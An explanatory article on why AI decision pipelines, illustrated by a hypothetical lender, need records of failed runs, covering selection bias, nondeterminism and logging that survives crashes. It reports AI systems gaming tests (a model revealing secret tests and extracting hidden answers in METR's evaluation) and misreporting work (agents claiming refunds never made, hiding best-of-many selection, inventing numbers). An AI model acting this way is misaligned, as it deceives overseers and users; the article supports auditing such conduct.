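# Logging failed runs and auditing AI decision pipelines: the records needed to detect systemic errors

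## What a decision pipeline does and what its records are for

An AI decision pipeline is a chain of automated steps, sometimes with people involved, that turns an incoming case into a decision or an action. Banks use these pipelines for loan applications, employers for job applications, and public agencies for benefit claims. A step may be ordinary code, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories), or a language model, which reads documents and writes text. Any step can fail, and the damage often appears several steps later. Organisations record what each step did so they can find out what went wrong and, above all, whether it keeps happening.

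A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Each comes with supporting documents such as payslips and bank statements, and 1,000 of the applications include handwritten documents. A language model first extracts the applicant's income, employer and existing debts. The pipeline then makes a routing decision, sending simple files to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a large, expensive one. That model looks up the applicant's credit data and drafts an assessment. Fixed rules check the draft, for instance whether the applicant's income covers the repayment. Finally, the pipeline approves the loan, declines it, or passes the file to a loan officer.

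### Runs, traces and audit trails

A run is one application's passage through this chain, from intake to whatever end it reaches. A step is one unit of work inside a run, such as the credit lookup. People often confuse the two kinds of record that describe these steps, logs and traces. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used open-source standard for monitoring software, defines a log as a timestamped message from some component, which need not belong to any particular request. A trace follows a single request through every component it touches. The lender's log mixes lines from thousands of applications, while its trace of one application lists that run's steps in order, with their inputs, outputs and times.

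If every log line carries identifiers for its run, its step and the step that started it, software can rebuild the run from the log. The blogger suzyahyah gives the example of an airline-booking agent (a language model that calls tools in a loop until it considers the task done) that searches for the same flight three times and finds none each time. Separate log lines would record three successful tool calls, but grouping them by run shows that the agent is repeating the same search. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account by lethain, describes a team that began with printed server logs, then posted each run's settings and a link to a chat channel, and found debugging easy only once it could view every step in a run.

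*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what happened in a run from what influenced the result and from what justified it. The lender's trace can show that the model received a credit report before it recommended a decline. Even a complete trace does not establish whether the recommendation would have differed without the report, or whether the report warranted a decline. The model's own explanation does not settle either question, since it is also model output.

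An audit trail is a chronological record that must allow people who were not there, and who may not trust the organisation that kept it, to reconstruct what was done, by which version and on whose authority. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from inception to result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that any later change to the record must leave evidence, and that the record should include approvals and waivers as well as technical events.

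Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case similar to the lender's. A bank's assistant recommends a mortgage, and the underwriters later tell the customer that it was unsuitable. Months afterwards, the bank wants to know which model version was live in that channel, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved it. They argue that in many deployments the answers are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

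Records that meet this standard let the lender explain an individual decision to an applicant, a court or a regulator, and find faults that recur across many applications. They also let it notice when the applications shift, the pipeline starts to behave differently or its outputs grow more alike.

Monitoring a system's health relies on metrics, which are numbers aggregated over a period, such as requests per minute, average response time, and the share of calls that return an error. The lender needs metrics to learn within minutes that the credit service is down. But the lender cannot recover individual cases from an average, and a healthy average does not rule out bad decisions. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the customer's cart.

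*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system in continuous use. In each, something had broken while all automated indicators stayed green, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and roughly 70% were discovered by a person reading the output. The study shows how long such failures can go undetected, but not how common they are elsewhere, because Wu selected the incidents for being silent and the system's own operators classified them.

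### How a run ends

A run through the lender's pipeline can end in eight ways.

| Ending | An instance at the lender | What the pipeline registers at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A typed application passes every step and the lender approves it on correct figures | Normal completion |
| Crash | A damaged bank-statement file stops the extraction program | An error |
| Timeout | The credit service does not answer within the time limit and the pipeline gives up | An error |
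| Refusal | The model declines to assess a file because it takes a line in a bank statement for a sign of crime | A completed response with a refusal marker |
| Rejection by a check | The extracted monthly income is higher than the yearly income, and a rule blocks the draft | A failed check |
| Abandonment | The lender asks for a clearer photo of a payslip and the applicant never sends one | Nothing, unless someone has set a deadline |
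| Human override | The pipeline recommends a decline; a loan officer reads the papers and approves | A final decision that differs from the recommendation |
| Silent failure | The model reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, an income of 2,700 becomes 2,100, every check passes and the pipeline declines the loan | Normal completion |

The six endings from crash to human override count as failed runs. A silent failure finishes normally but gives a wrong result, so its record is at first identical to that of a success. It can be moved to the correct row only after later evidence, such as a complaint or a second reading of the payslip, reveals the error. An override shows that the officer and the pipeline disagreed, but the officer may have been wrong.

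The lender cannot take these categories directly from its suppliers. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for developers who build on Claude models, lists refusal and reaching a length limit alongside the natural end of an answer. All of these arrive inside a successful response, and Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* reserves the word "errors" for requests that the service failed to process. A lender that counts only errors will therefore count refusals as successes. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* page, which covers Amazon's Bedrock model service, has further values for blocked content and malformed output. Neither list has or could have a value for a wrong answer, because the service has no independent record of what the applicant earns.

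Abandonment is missing from both lists because it happens between the lender and the applicant, outside the model call. Mortgage reporting has long included it. US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rules require lenders to report applications that they denied or closed as incomplete, and those that applicants withdrew or did not accept after approval.

It is hard to say how large the last row of the table might be for lending, but there are measurements for agents on test tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service, of which 1,730 failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent's closing message claimed an action, such as a refund, that had never taken place. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. In a second set of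 tasks, with coding agents, the share reached 75.8%, excluding runs in which the agent stopped without reporting any status.

### One-off mistakes and systemic errors

A model that guesses wrong when a coffee stain hides a digit on a payslip has made a one-off mistake. If the model misreads the digit 7 whenever people write it in a certain way, the lender has a systemic error, one that recurs across runs for the same reason. The two look the same in the trace of a single run, which shows the wrong income but not what happened with other payslips.

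Comparing runs shows the difference, but only if the total number of runs is known. Suppose reviewers check a month's applications and find 60 wrong incomes, 30 among the 1,000 applications with handwritten documents and 30 among the 9,000 without. The error rates are 3% and about 0.3%, a difference that the equal error counts hide. If handwriting made no difference, roughly 6 of the 60 errors would have been in applications with handwritten documents. The totals must include runs that crashed or that applicants abandoned, because leaving them out can bias both rates.

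The rates show where the problem is but not what causes it. Handwritten payslips may come mostly from small employers, whose papers also differ in other ways, so the lender has to read the individual traces to see what the 30 cases have in common.

The Apple Card dispute illustrates the difference between explaining individual decisions and checking for bias across many. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card underwritten by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's. Others reported similar gaps. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the bank could explain its decision for every person who complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, debt and missed payments. Those explanations could not show whether women as a group fared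 worse than men with equivalent credit, so the department ran a regression (a statistical comparison that holds other characteristics equal) on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no violation of fair-lending law.

The complaints alone would have been a poor sample because almost all of them came from people whose past experience with credit had led them to expect better terms. Applicants who were used to rejection had less reason to complain.

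### Why language-model steps are harder to reconstruct

The lender's rule that a repayment must fit within the income is fixed code. Given the same figures and the same version of the rule, it returns the same answer years later, so the lender can store the inputs and recompute the result when someone asks.

A language model offers no such guarantee. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates by their probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Its output can vary even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard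 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes simultaneous requests in batches. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, and it changes the order of the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found high unreliability at temperature zero in longer exchanges and attributed it to small differences that compound over tokens and turns.

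Routines that fix the order of the arithmetic can remedy this. Thinking Machines Lab used them and got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test, a batch of work took 42 seconds with the better version of these routines, up from 26 without them. But the lender can install them only if it runs the model on its own machines.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this instability across several models and types of processor, and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If this carries over to reading documents, a second run will usually reproduce the clear cases but may change the ambiguous ones, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and these are the cases where disputes arise. If a lender reruns a disputed March application in June, the result may differ, so the lender needs the output it stored in March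 to establish what the pipeline did.

Language-model steps can also go wrong without raising an error. Fixed code can do this too, but a model can produce a plausible result from almost any input. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes model-written database queries that run without errors but omit a filter the user asked for. At the lender, such a query might total existing debts but leave out joint accounts. In one incident Wu documented, an error page got into stored data, and the model turned it into an industry analysis of a platform crisis that never happened. The system delivered the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

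The fault can also start outside the model. A credit service might return a well-formed response with a success status code but the wrong person's debts. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a guard against such responses. The guard checks every tool result, re-checks any that fails and can withhold an answer. At a fault rate of 25%, agents without the guard gave wrong answers about a quarter of the time. With it, 3.3% of the answers were wrong, but the agents answered only 67% of the tasks. A lender that adopted such a guard would have fewer silent failures but more runs that visibly stop, and it could learn from those runs only if it kept records of them.

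## What discarding failed runs does to a result

The lender's easiest measure of quality is the share of completed runs that end in a correct decision. That measure leaves out every run that crashed, timed out or stopped at a check. The omission biases the measure when the missing runs differ from the rest, and they often do, because the damaged or unusual files that stop a pipeline also tend to be the ones it handles worst.

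### The size of the bias

Let Y be 1 if a run reaches a correct decision on an application and 0 otherwise, so a crashed run has Y = 0. Let S be 1 if the lender keeps the run in its data and 0 if it discards it. The lender wants E[Y], the mean of Y over all runs, but it can compute only E[Y | S = 1] from the runs it kept. This equals E[YS] / P(S = 1), because YS is 1 only for runs that are both correct and kept.

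The covariance of Y and S measures how far the two rise and fall together. By definition, Cov(Y, S) = E[YS] − E[Y] × P(S = 1). Solving this for E[YS] and dividing by P(S = 1) gives the selection bias:

E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

The bias is zero when the choice to keep a run does not depend on its outcome, as when the lender deletes every tenth run to save space. It is positive when failed runs are missing from the records. It is negative when a team stores only the runs that raised an alarm, which makes the pipeline look worse than it is. The formula does not include the number of runs, so collecting more runs in the same way does not reduce the bias.

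In another month at the lender, 600 of the 10,000 runs fail. Half of the failures are among the 1,000 applications with handwritten documents, and half are among the other 9,000. In both groups, 97% of completed runs end in a correct decision.

| | Handwritten documents | Other applications | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Failed runs | 300 (30%) | 300 (3.3%) | 600 (6%) |
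| Completed runs | 700 | 8,700 | 9,400 |
| Correct decisions | 679 | 8,439 | 9,118 |
| Correct, as a share of completed runs | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct, as a share of all applications | 67.9% | 93.8% | 91.2% |

In a log of completed runs, the two groups fare equally well, although applicants with handwritten documents are about 26 percentage points less likely to get a correct decision. For the handwritten group, the covariance is 0.679 − 0.679 × 0.7, or about 0.204, and dividing by 0.7 gives a bias of 29.1 points. For the other applications, the bias is 3.2 points. A year of completed runs would make matters worse in one respect, because the 8,400 completed handwritten cases would give a narrow interval around the wrong quantity (the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 96.6% to 97.4%).

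The lender can correct the figure with only a count of the failed runs in each group, even if it doesn't know what happened in those runs. Since each failed run has Y = 0, the true share correct is the share correct among completed runs multiplied by the share of runs that completed, here 0.97 × 0.70 = 67.9%.

Treating every failed run as an incorrect decision is itself a choice. A loan officer may pick up a crashed file and decide it properly. If the lender wants to know how many applicants got the right decision from anyone, and has no results for the failed runs, it can only state limits. Between 67.9% and 97.9% of the handwritten applications ended correctly, against 93.8% to 97.1% of the others. The width of each range equals the share of runs that are missing. (Outcomes can also be missing because of where the pipeline sent a case, since nobody learns whether a declined applicant would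 have repaid.)

Accuracy on completed runs can rise while the service gets worse. Suppose the lender tightens a check so that it blocks 500 more runs, of which 200 would have ended in a wrong decision and 300 in a correct one. Accuracy on completed runs rises from 97% to 99.1%, but the share of all applications correctly decided falls from 91.2% to 88.2%. The lender may still want the stricter check if a wrong decision does more harm than a delay, but it cannot judge this from accuracy on completed runs alone.

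*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an independent test of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Five of its 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. Discarding the five failed runs raises the share of attempts that produced a manuscript without such numbers from 25% (three of 12) to 43% (three of seven).

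### Reporting the best of several attempts

A larger bias arises when an evaluator runs the same task several times and reports only the best result. If an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts and makes five independent attempts at each task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The evaluator would then report a success rate of 67%, a bias of 47 points. In the formula, S = 1 for only one run in five.

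The 67% is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who can test all five results and keep the one that works. It doesn't apply to lending, because a loan applicant gets one decision and the lender has no test that picks out the correct assessment among five. The calculation also assumes independent attempts. If the agent always succeeds on the same fifth of the tasks and always fails on the rest, five attempts succeed no more often than one.

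With numerical scores, noise alone produces the same effect. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports 5,024 runs of small coding agents and puts the standard deviation of a single score from a hosted model at about 1.56 tasks out of 58. If such scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five identical attempts will on average beat the typical one by about 1.8 tasks. Three modified agents in the project had come out ahead in an initial comparison. On new tasks their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and even the largest did not pass a test across different code repositories. The project's explanation is that the leader of such a comparison "is ahead by selection".

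Telling a real difference from luck can take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, needed about 21 runs with each model to detect the effect of a model upgrade, and roughly 39 to 113 to tell one agent from another on the same model. The highest scores came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules of the task. An evaluator who picks the highest-scoring run is therefore more likely to pick an invalid one, and the paper recommends auditing runs before ranking them.

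AI agents that do research can also select results this way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed awareness of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

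Statistical tests don't protect against chance findings if nobody counts the attempts. Someone who tests 20 useless changes at the conventional 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that these agents now routinely compute significance but have no comparable mechanism for deciding whether a test is appropriate or for correcting for repeated attempts.

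Some developers report their failures as well as their successes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that its agents worked on four research ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and one led to a published paper. That published paper alone would have suggested that the system works. The developers also released the prompts and outputs, and listed recurring faults, such as agents declaring success despite obvious failure.

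### Runs that break the rules

A run that reaches the right answer by a forbidden method is harder to classify than a crashed run, which has no answer to score. The classification can largely determine the result. For example, in June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different figures from the same runs.

METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the estimated length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not describe how long the model can keep working.

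METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

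| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | METR gives none |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, from 11.3 hours to 270 hours, and also changes the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lower estimate would place the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the higher one is nearly seven working weeks.

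Discarding the cheating runs produced the least certain estimate. The upper end of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and almost 900 times the lower end. The interval widened because discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks. Long tasks matter most for estimating a long horizon, and the test has few of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had reported 2 hours 42 minutes with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, whose upper end is less than five times the lower.

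METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The other two depend heavily on which runs METR detected as cheating and how it treated them. The right treatment depends on how the model would have done on those tasks had it kept to the rules, which the runs do not show. Discarding the cheating runs inflates the result if the model cheated mainly where it could not have succeeded honestly, while counting them as failures understates its ability if it would often have succeeded anyway. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

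METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. It understood that review to be about confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions in response.

### Selection inside automated research systems

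METR published all three figures, so readers can see how much the treatment matters. A system that designs its own experiments and writes the paper may choose among results without disclosing it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, do this. Both systems take a research task, propose a method, write and run the code, and draft a paper.

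Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have been in the training data of the underlying language models. The systems had to build a classifier that predicts whether a hidden rule accepts or rejects a sequence of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

Machine-learning researchers normally split such data in three. They fit a model on the training set, choose among versions on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end. If they choose by test score, they report the highest of several scores that vary partly by chance, so the reported score is too high. Both systems produce several candidate results, and a component called the reward function selects one to develop further or report. Its inputs include the test scores.

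To find out whether test scores influenced the selection, Luo and colleagues picked five candidates from each of 20 research projects, choosing them so that their ranking was the same on training, validation and test performance. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. They ran each system's selection ten times per project on each version, which gave 200 trials per condition. A selector that relied on training and validation results would have chosen the same way in both.

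With the original scores, Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation results in 78.5% of trials and the one with the worst in 1%. With the scores reversed, those rates changed to 43.5% and 10%. The AI Scientist v2 shifted further, choosing the best candidate in 31.5% of trials instead of 82%, and the worst in 49% instead of 0%.

The experiment shows that test scores influence which candidate is selected, strongly in one system and moderately in the other. It does not measure how much this inflates published results, because real candidates rarely have test scores that rank them in exactly the reverse order of their validation scores. The evidence is also weaker than 200 trials suggest, because ten trials on the same project are not independent, and the reported significance tests do not account for this. A change from 0% to 49% would still be hard to attribute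 to chance. The design of the systems suggests that withholding test scores until after selection would directly fix the problem.

The study also found that neither system trained on the test data or appeared to choose its performance measure to flatter its results. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had made themselves, without always disclosing this in their papers. Luo and colleagues had scrambled some labels so that no legitimate method should score much above 70% or 80%, yet the AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In one Agent Laboratory run, the log recorded that the data had been replaced for faster training or prototyping, but the paper did not disclose the replacement.

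### Auditing with and without the records

If the logs contain what the papers omit, an auditor who reads them should catch more faults. To test this, Luo and colleagues built 200 research projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the fault, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the logs and the code.

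| Fault | Accuracy: paper alone | Accuracy: with logs and code | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
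| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Adding the records raised the share of selective reporting cases it caught from one third to two thirds. Discarding runs conceals selective reporting, which an auditor can detect by comparing the reported result with the other results in the log.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Luo and colleagues added the logs and the code together. They attribute some of the gains to each, but the published comparison cannot separate the two effects, so an organisation deciding what to store cannot tell from it how much each contributed. The auditor's instructions also described the particular fault to look for, which an auditor of a real system might not know in advance.

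Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' output, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand. For data leakage, they edited the code so that the training set included the test set, and changed the logs to match. The two faults they name as planted, leakage and misuse of measures, show the largest improvements, 34.5 and 24.5 points. The improvements for the other two were 15 and 16.5 points. These smaller gains may be a better guide to faults that arise on their own.

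The false alarm rate, which matters most in practice, fell from 44.3% to 30.0%, but this is still high when faults are uncommon. If 100 papers in 1,000 contain a given fault, an auditor with these error rates will correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags will be correct. Such an auditor is useful for choosing which papers a person should read first, but not for determining which are faulty.

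The journal version of the study, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), reports higher accuracy, at 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the full records. This is not an independent replication, because the same team produced both sets of figures. The later test also still mixes natural faults with induced ones.

Work on newer systems supports the general finding but does not repeat either experiment. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system whose reviewers compared every claim in its papers with the code, logs and raw outputs. They found numbers that nobody could trace to a result and descriptions that did not match the code. A review of the text alone would miss these faults. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), from the developers of another system, notes that if every reported ablation study (a test that removes one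 component at a time) were invented, an AI reviewer limited to the text could not detect it.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) shows how much an agent's summary can differ from its own log. It examined logged experiments in which agents tried to improve chip designs or speed up language model training. Results that an agent read as improvements had actually beaten its previous best 29% of the time in the chip tasks and 16% of the time in the training tasks. Later experiments still built on 52% of these supposed improvements in the chip tasks and 91% in the training tasks.

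For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by contrast, evaluators read the raw model calls and all the committed code behind two papers by newer agents and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. They could reach this conclusion only because they had the complete record. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, though some of the evaluators' collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was itself a fault. Two papers are too few to show that newer agents no longer report results selectively.

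### Runs that may be left out

There are good reasons to exclude some runs. If a power cut stops the test machine, the interrupted runs contain no information about the model, and counting them as failures would make the model look worse than it is. The formula supports excluding them, because interruptions that are independent of the outcome have zero covariance with it.

However, interruptions are less random than they look. Suppose the lender's pipeline takes ten minutes to process an application with handwritten documents and one minute to process any other. Each handwritten application is then ten times as likely to be running when the power fails. Handwritten applications make up 10% of the total but would account for about 53% of the interrupted runs. The applications themselves may also cause an "outage", as when a very large scanned file exhausts the server's memory.

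The success rate can also be inflated when an evaluator decides which crashes were caused by the machine after seeing the results, because the evaluator will be tempted to excuse failures and keep successes. Rerunning only the failed runs has the same effect, because it gives them a second chance to succeed.

The answer to both problems is to set the rule for discarding runs before any of them start. The rule should depend on something other than the outcome, such as the server's downtime log, and apply to every run in that period, including those that finished correctly. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) has such a protocol for comparing machine-learning methods. The protocol keeps failures such as diverging calculations and malformed updates in the total, defines running out of budget separately from failing to execute, and forbids dropping failed seeds (random starting points) from the average.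 *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and calls for AI-generated hypotheses and experiments to be publicly registered in advance, as medicine requires for clinical trials.

A rule fixed beforehand does not guarantee a sound result. METR had one for cheating, and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was still not robust. Readers also need the number of runs excluded in each group, because it limits how much the exclusion can change the result. If the lender leaves out 40 of 10,000 runs, the overall share of correct decisions can move by at most 0.4 points. If it leaves out 300 of the 1,000 handwritten cases, the share for that group can move by up to 30 points, and readers could not learn the correct decisions for those applications even from a convincing account of the outage.

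## Why failed runs disappear and how to keep them

A rule for excluding runs can be applied only to runs that left a record. Failed runs can also go missing without anyone deciding to exclude them, such as when a crash destroys the log or a retry replaces the first result. These losses can bias results just as deliberate exclusion does, and nobody knows how many runs are missing.

### Crashes that destroy the log

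Sending a record over the network after every step would slow a program down, so logging software usually collects records in memory and sends them in batches. OpenTelemetry calls the record of one step a span. Its C++ reference page, *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*, gives a default interval of five seconds between batches and a limit of 2,048 spans in memory, beyond which the library drops spans. Atlan, a data-management company, warns users of its tracing software that a process loses its spans if it exits before sending them.

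The step that was running when the process crashed may leave no span, because OpenTelemetry's software normally sends a span only after the step has ended. If a damaged bank statement exhausts the lender's server memory during extraction, the extraction span never ends, and the spans from the previous few seconds are lost because they were still in memory when the process crashed. The log looks the same as if the loan application had never arrived. arminru (2019), an OpenTelemetry contributor, proposed sending unfinished spans too, and *Visibility Challenge*, another proposal from the project's discussion forum, would send them at regular intervals.

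To keep failed runs from disappearing, the pipeline should write a start record before it does any work on an application. The record needs little more than the run's identifier, the time and the type of document. The pipeline must write it straight to permanent storage and wait for confirmation. This delay is acceptable once per application, even if it would be too slow for every step. When the run finishes, the pipeline writes an end record with the outcome. Because a crashed process can't log its own crash, a separate program outside the pipeline looks for starts without an end and marks them as failed once a deadline has passed.

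The deadline depends on what the run is waiting for. An hour is more than enough for automated steps that take ten minutes, but an application can wait days for a loan officer or a clearer photo. The pipeline can record when such a wait begins and set a separate deadline for it. If a run finishes after the program has marked it as failed, the pipeline adds a new end record and keeps the earlier one.

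Another safeguard is to observe the pipeline from outside. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes a tool called AgentSight that monitors an agent's model calls through the operating system and the encryption software. AgentSight doesn't depend on the agent's own logging code, but it captures less of the agent's internal context, so someone has to work out which step caused which call.

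Records can also get lost on their way to storage. OpenTelemetry's collector, a program that gathers spans and forwards them, holds data in a queue while the storage system is unreachable. OpenTelemetry warns that, by default, the collector stops retrying after five minutes and drops the oldest data. A 20-minute network fault could therefore erase most of the traces from that period. If the same fault cut off the credit service, the missing traces would come from the runs most likely to have failed. A longer retry limit helps, and OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* recommends keeping the queue on disk so that it survives if the collector restarts.

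### Code that writes no log

A start record also helps when nobody has written code to log a particular failure. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of distributed systems such as Hadoop, which spreads data processing over many machines. In that analysis, many failures produced no log entry.

Machine-learning code may contain less logging than other software. Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023), in *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 110 open-source projects and found that 78% contained at least one logging statement, a line of code that writes to a log. The projects averaged one logging statement per 290 lines of code, whereas earlier studies had found one per 30 lines in C and C++ programs and one per 51 in Java. In a sample of the statements from the machine-learning projects, 35.8% belonged to model training, 6.2% to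 evaluation and 3.7% to deployment.

These percentages don't show that deployment code logs less per line, because the projects also contain more training code. Half of the projects had 20 or fewer GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, so many may never have handled real cases. The study also predates most of today's tools for tracing agents.

Wang and colleagues compared 16 approaches to agent logging and found that most record individual model and tool calls, but fewer record the exchanges between agents or the permissions under which an agent acted. None of their ten criteria covers whether a record survives a crash, so the comparison doesn't show which approaches are best at keeping failed runs. They also cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which 21% of companies had a mature governance model for autonomous agents, but a company with such a model can still keep incomplete logs.

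Wang and colleagues warn that no later analysis can faithfully recover evidence that a system did not record while running. The lender can reduce this risk by using a wrapper, code that surrounds the whole run, to write the start and end records. If the inner code doesn't handle an error, the error reaches the wrapper, which records a failure even if no developer foresaw that error.

### Retries that overwrite the first attempt

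Pipelines often retry a failed step because some faults, such as an overloaded credit service, clear up within seconds. If every attempt writes to the same place in the database, the last result replaces the earlier ones. Suppose a lender's pipeline calls a credit service that fails on 20% of calls, and it tries up to three times. If the failures are independent, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of runs fail at this step, and the service appears to work 99.2% of the time in the stored results. The lender would have little warning until the service got much worse. At a failure rate of 40% per call, 6.4% of runs would fail.

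Retrying a language-model step can also change the answer. Suppose the model reads a payslip and extracts a monthly income higher than the yearly income. A rule rejects the result, and the pipeline reruns the step until the figures pass. The accepted figures satisfy the rule but may still be wrong. If the earlier readings are gone, a loan officer cannot see that the model gave different incomes for the same payslip.

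Some retries repeat an action that has already succeeded. Red Hat, a software company, describes an agent that created 43 duplicate support tickets overnight. The request to create a ticket had succeeded but the response timed out, so the agent kept trying. Red Hat uses this story to promote its own tracing tools, and it illustrates the problem without showing how often it happens. A timeout only means that no answer arrived in time, so the pipeline should record the outcome as unknown until it has checked whether the action took place.

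Numbering the attempts and never overwriting one solves all three problems. Each attempt gets its own start and end records, which include the run and step identifiers. The lender can then count attempts to judge the credit service and count runs to judge how applicants fared. If it mixed the two, an application that needed three attempts would count three times. When an applicant resubmits the same documents after a crash, the new run's records should include the old run's identifier.

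### Sampling before or after the outcome

Busy systems produce more traces than their owners want to store, so many owners keep only a sample. The standard software keeps every trace unless configured otherwise, according to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. Head sampling selects traces as early as possible, usually by a calculation on the trace's identifier. Tail sampling selects them after all or most of their steps have finished.

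Head sampling is simple and uses few resources, but it cannot take the outcome into account. At a rate of 10%, the lender would keep about 60 of its 600 failures. If a particular fault stops five runs a month, the lender has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of keeping none of them. A later error usually cannot restore a dropped trace. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends a setting for most systems in which the software drops any step started by a step it has already decided to drop.

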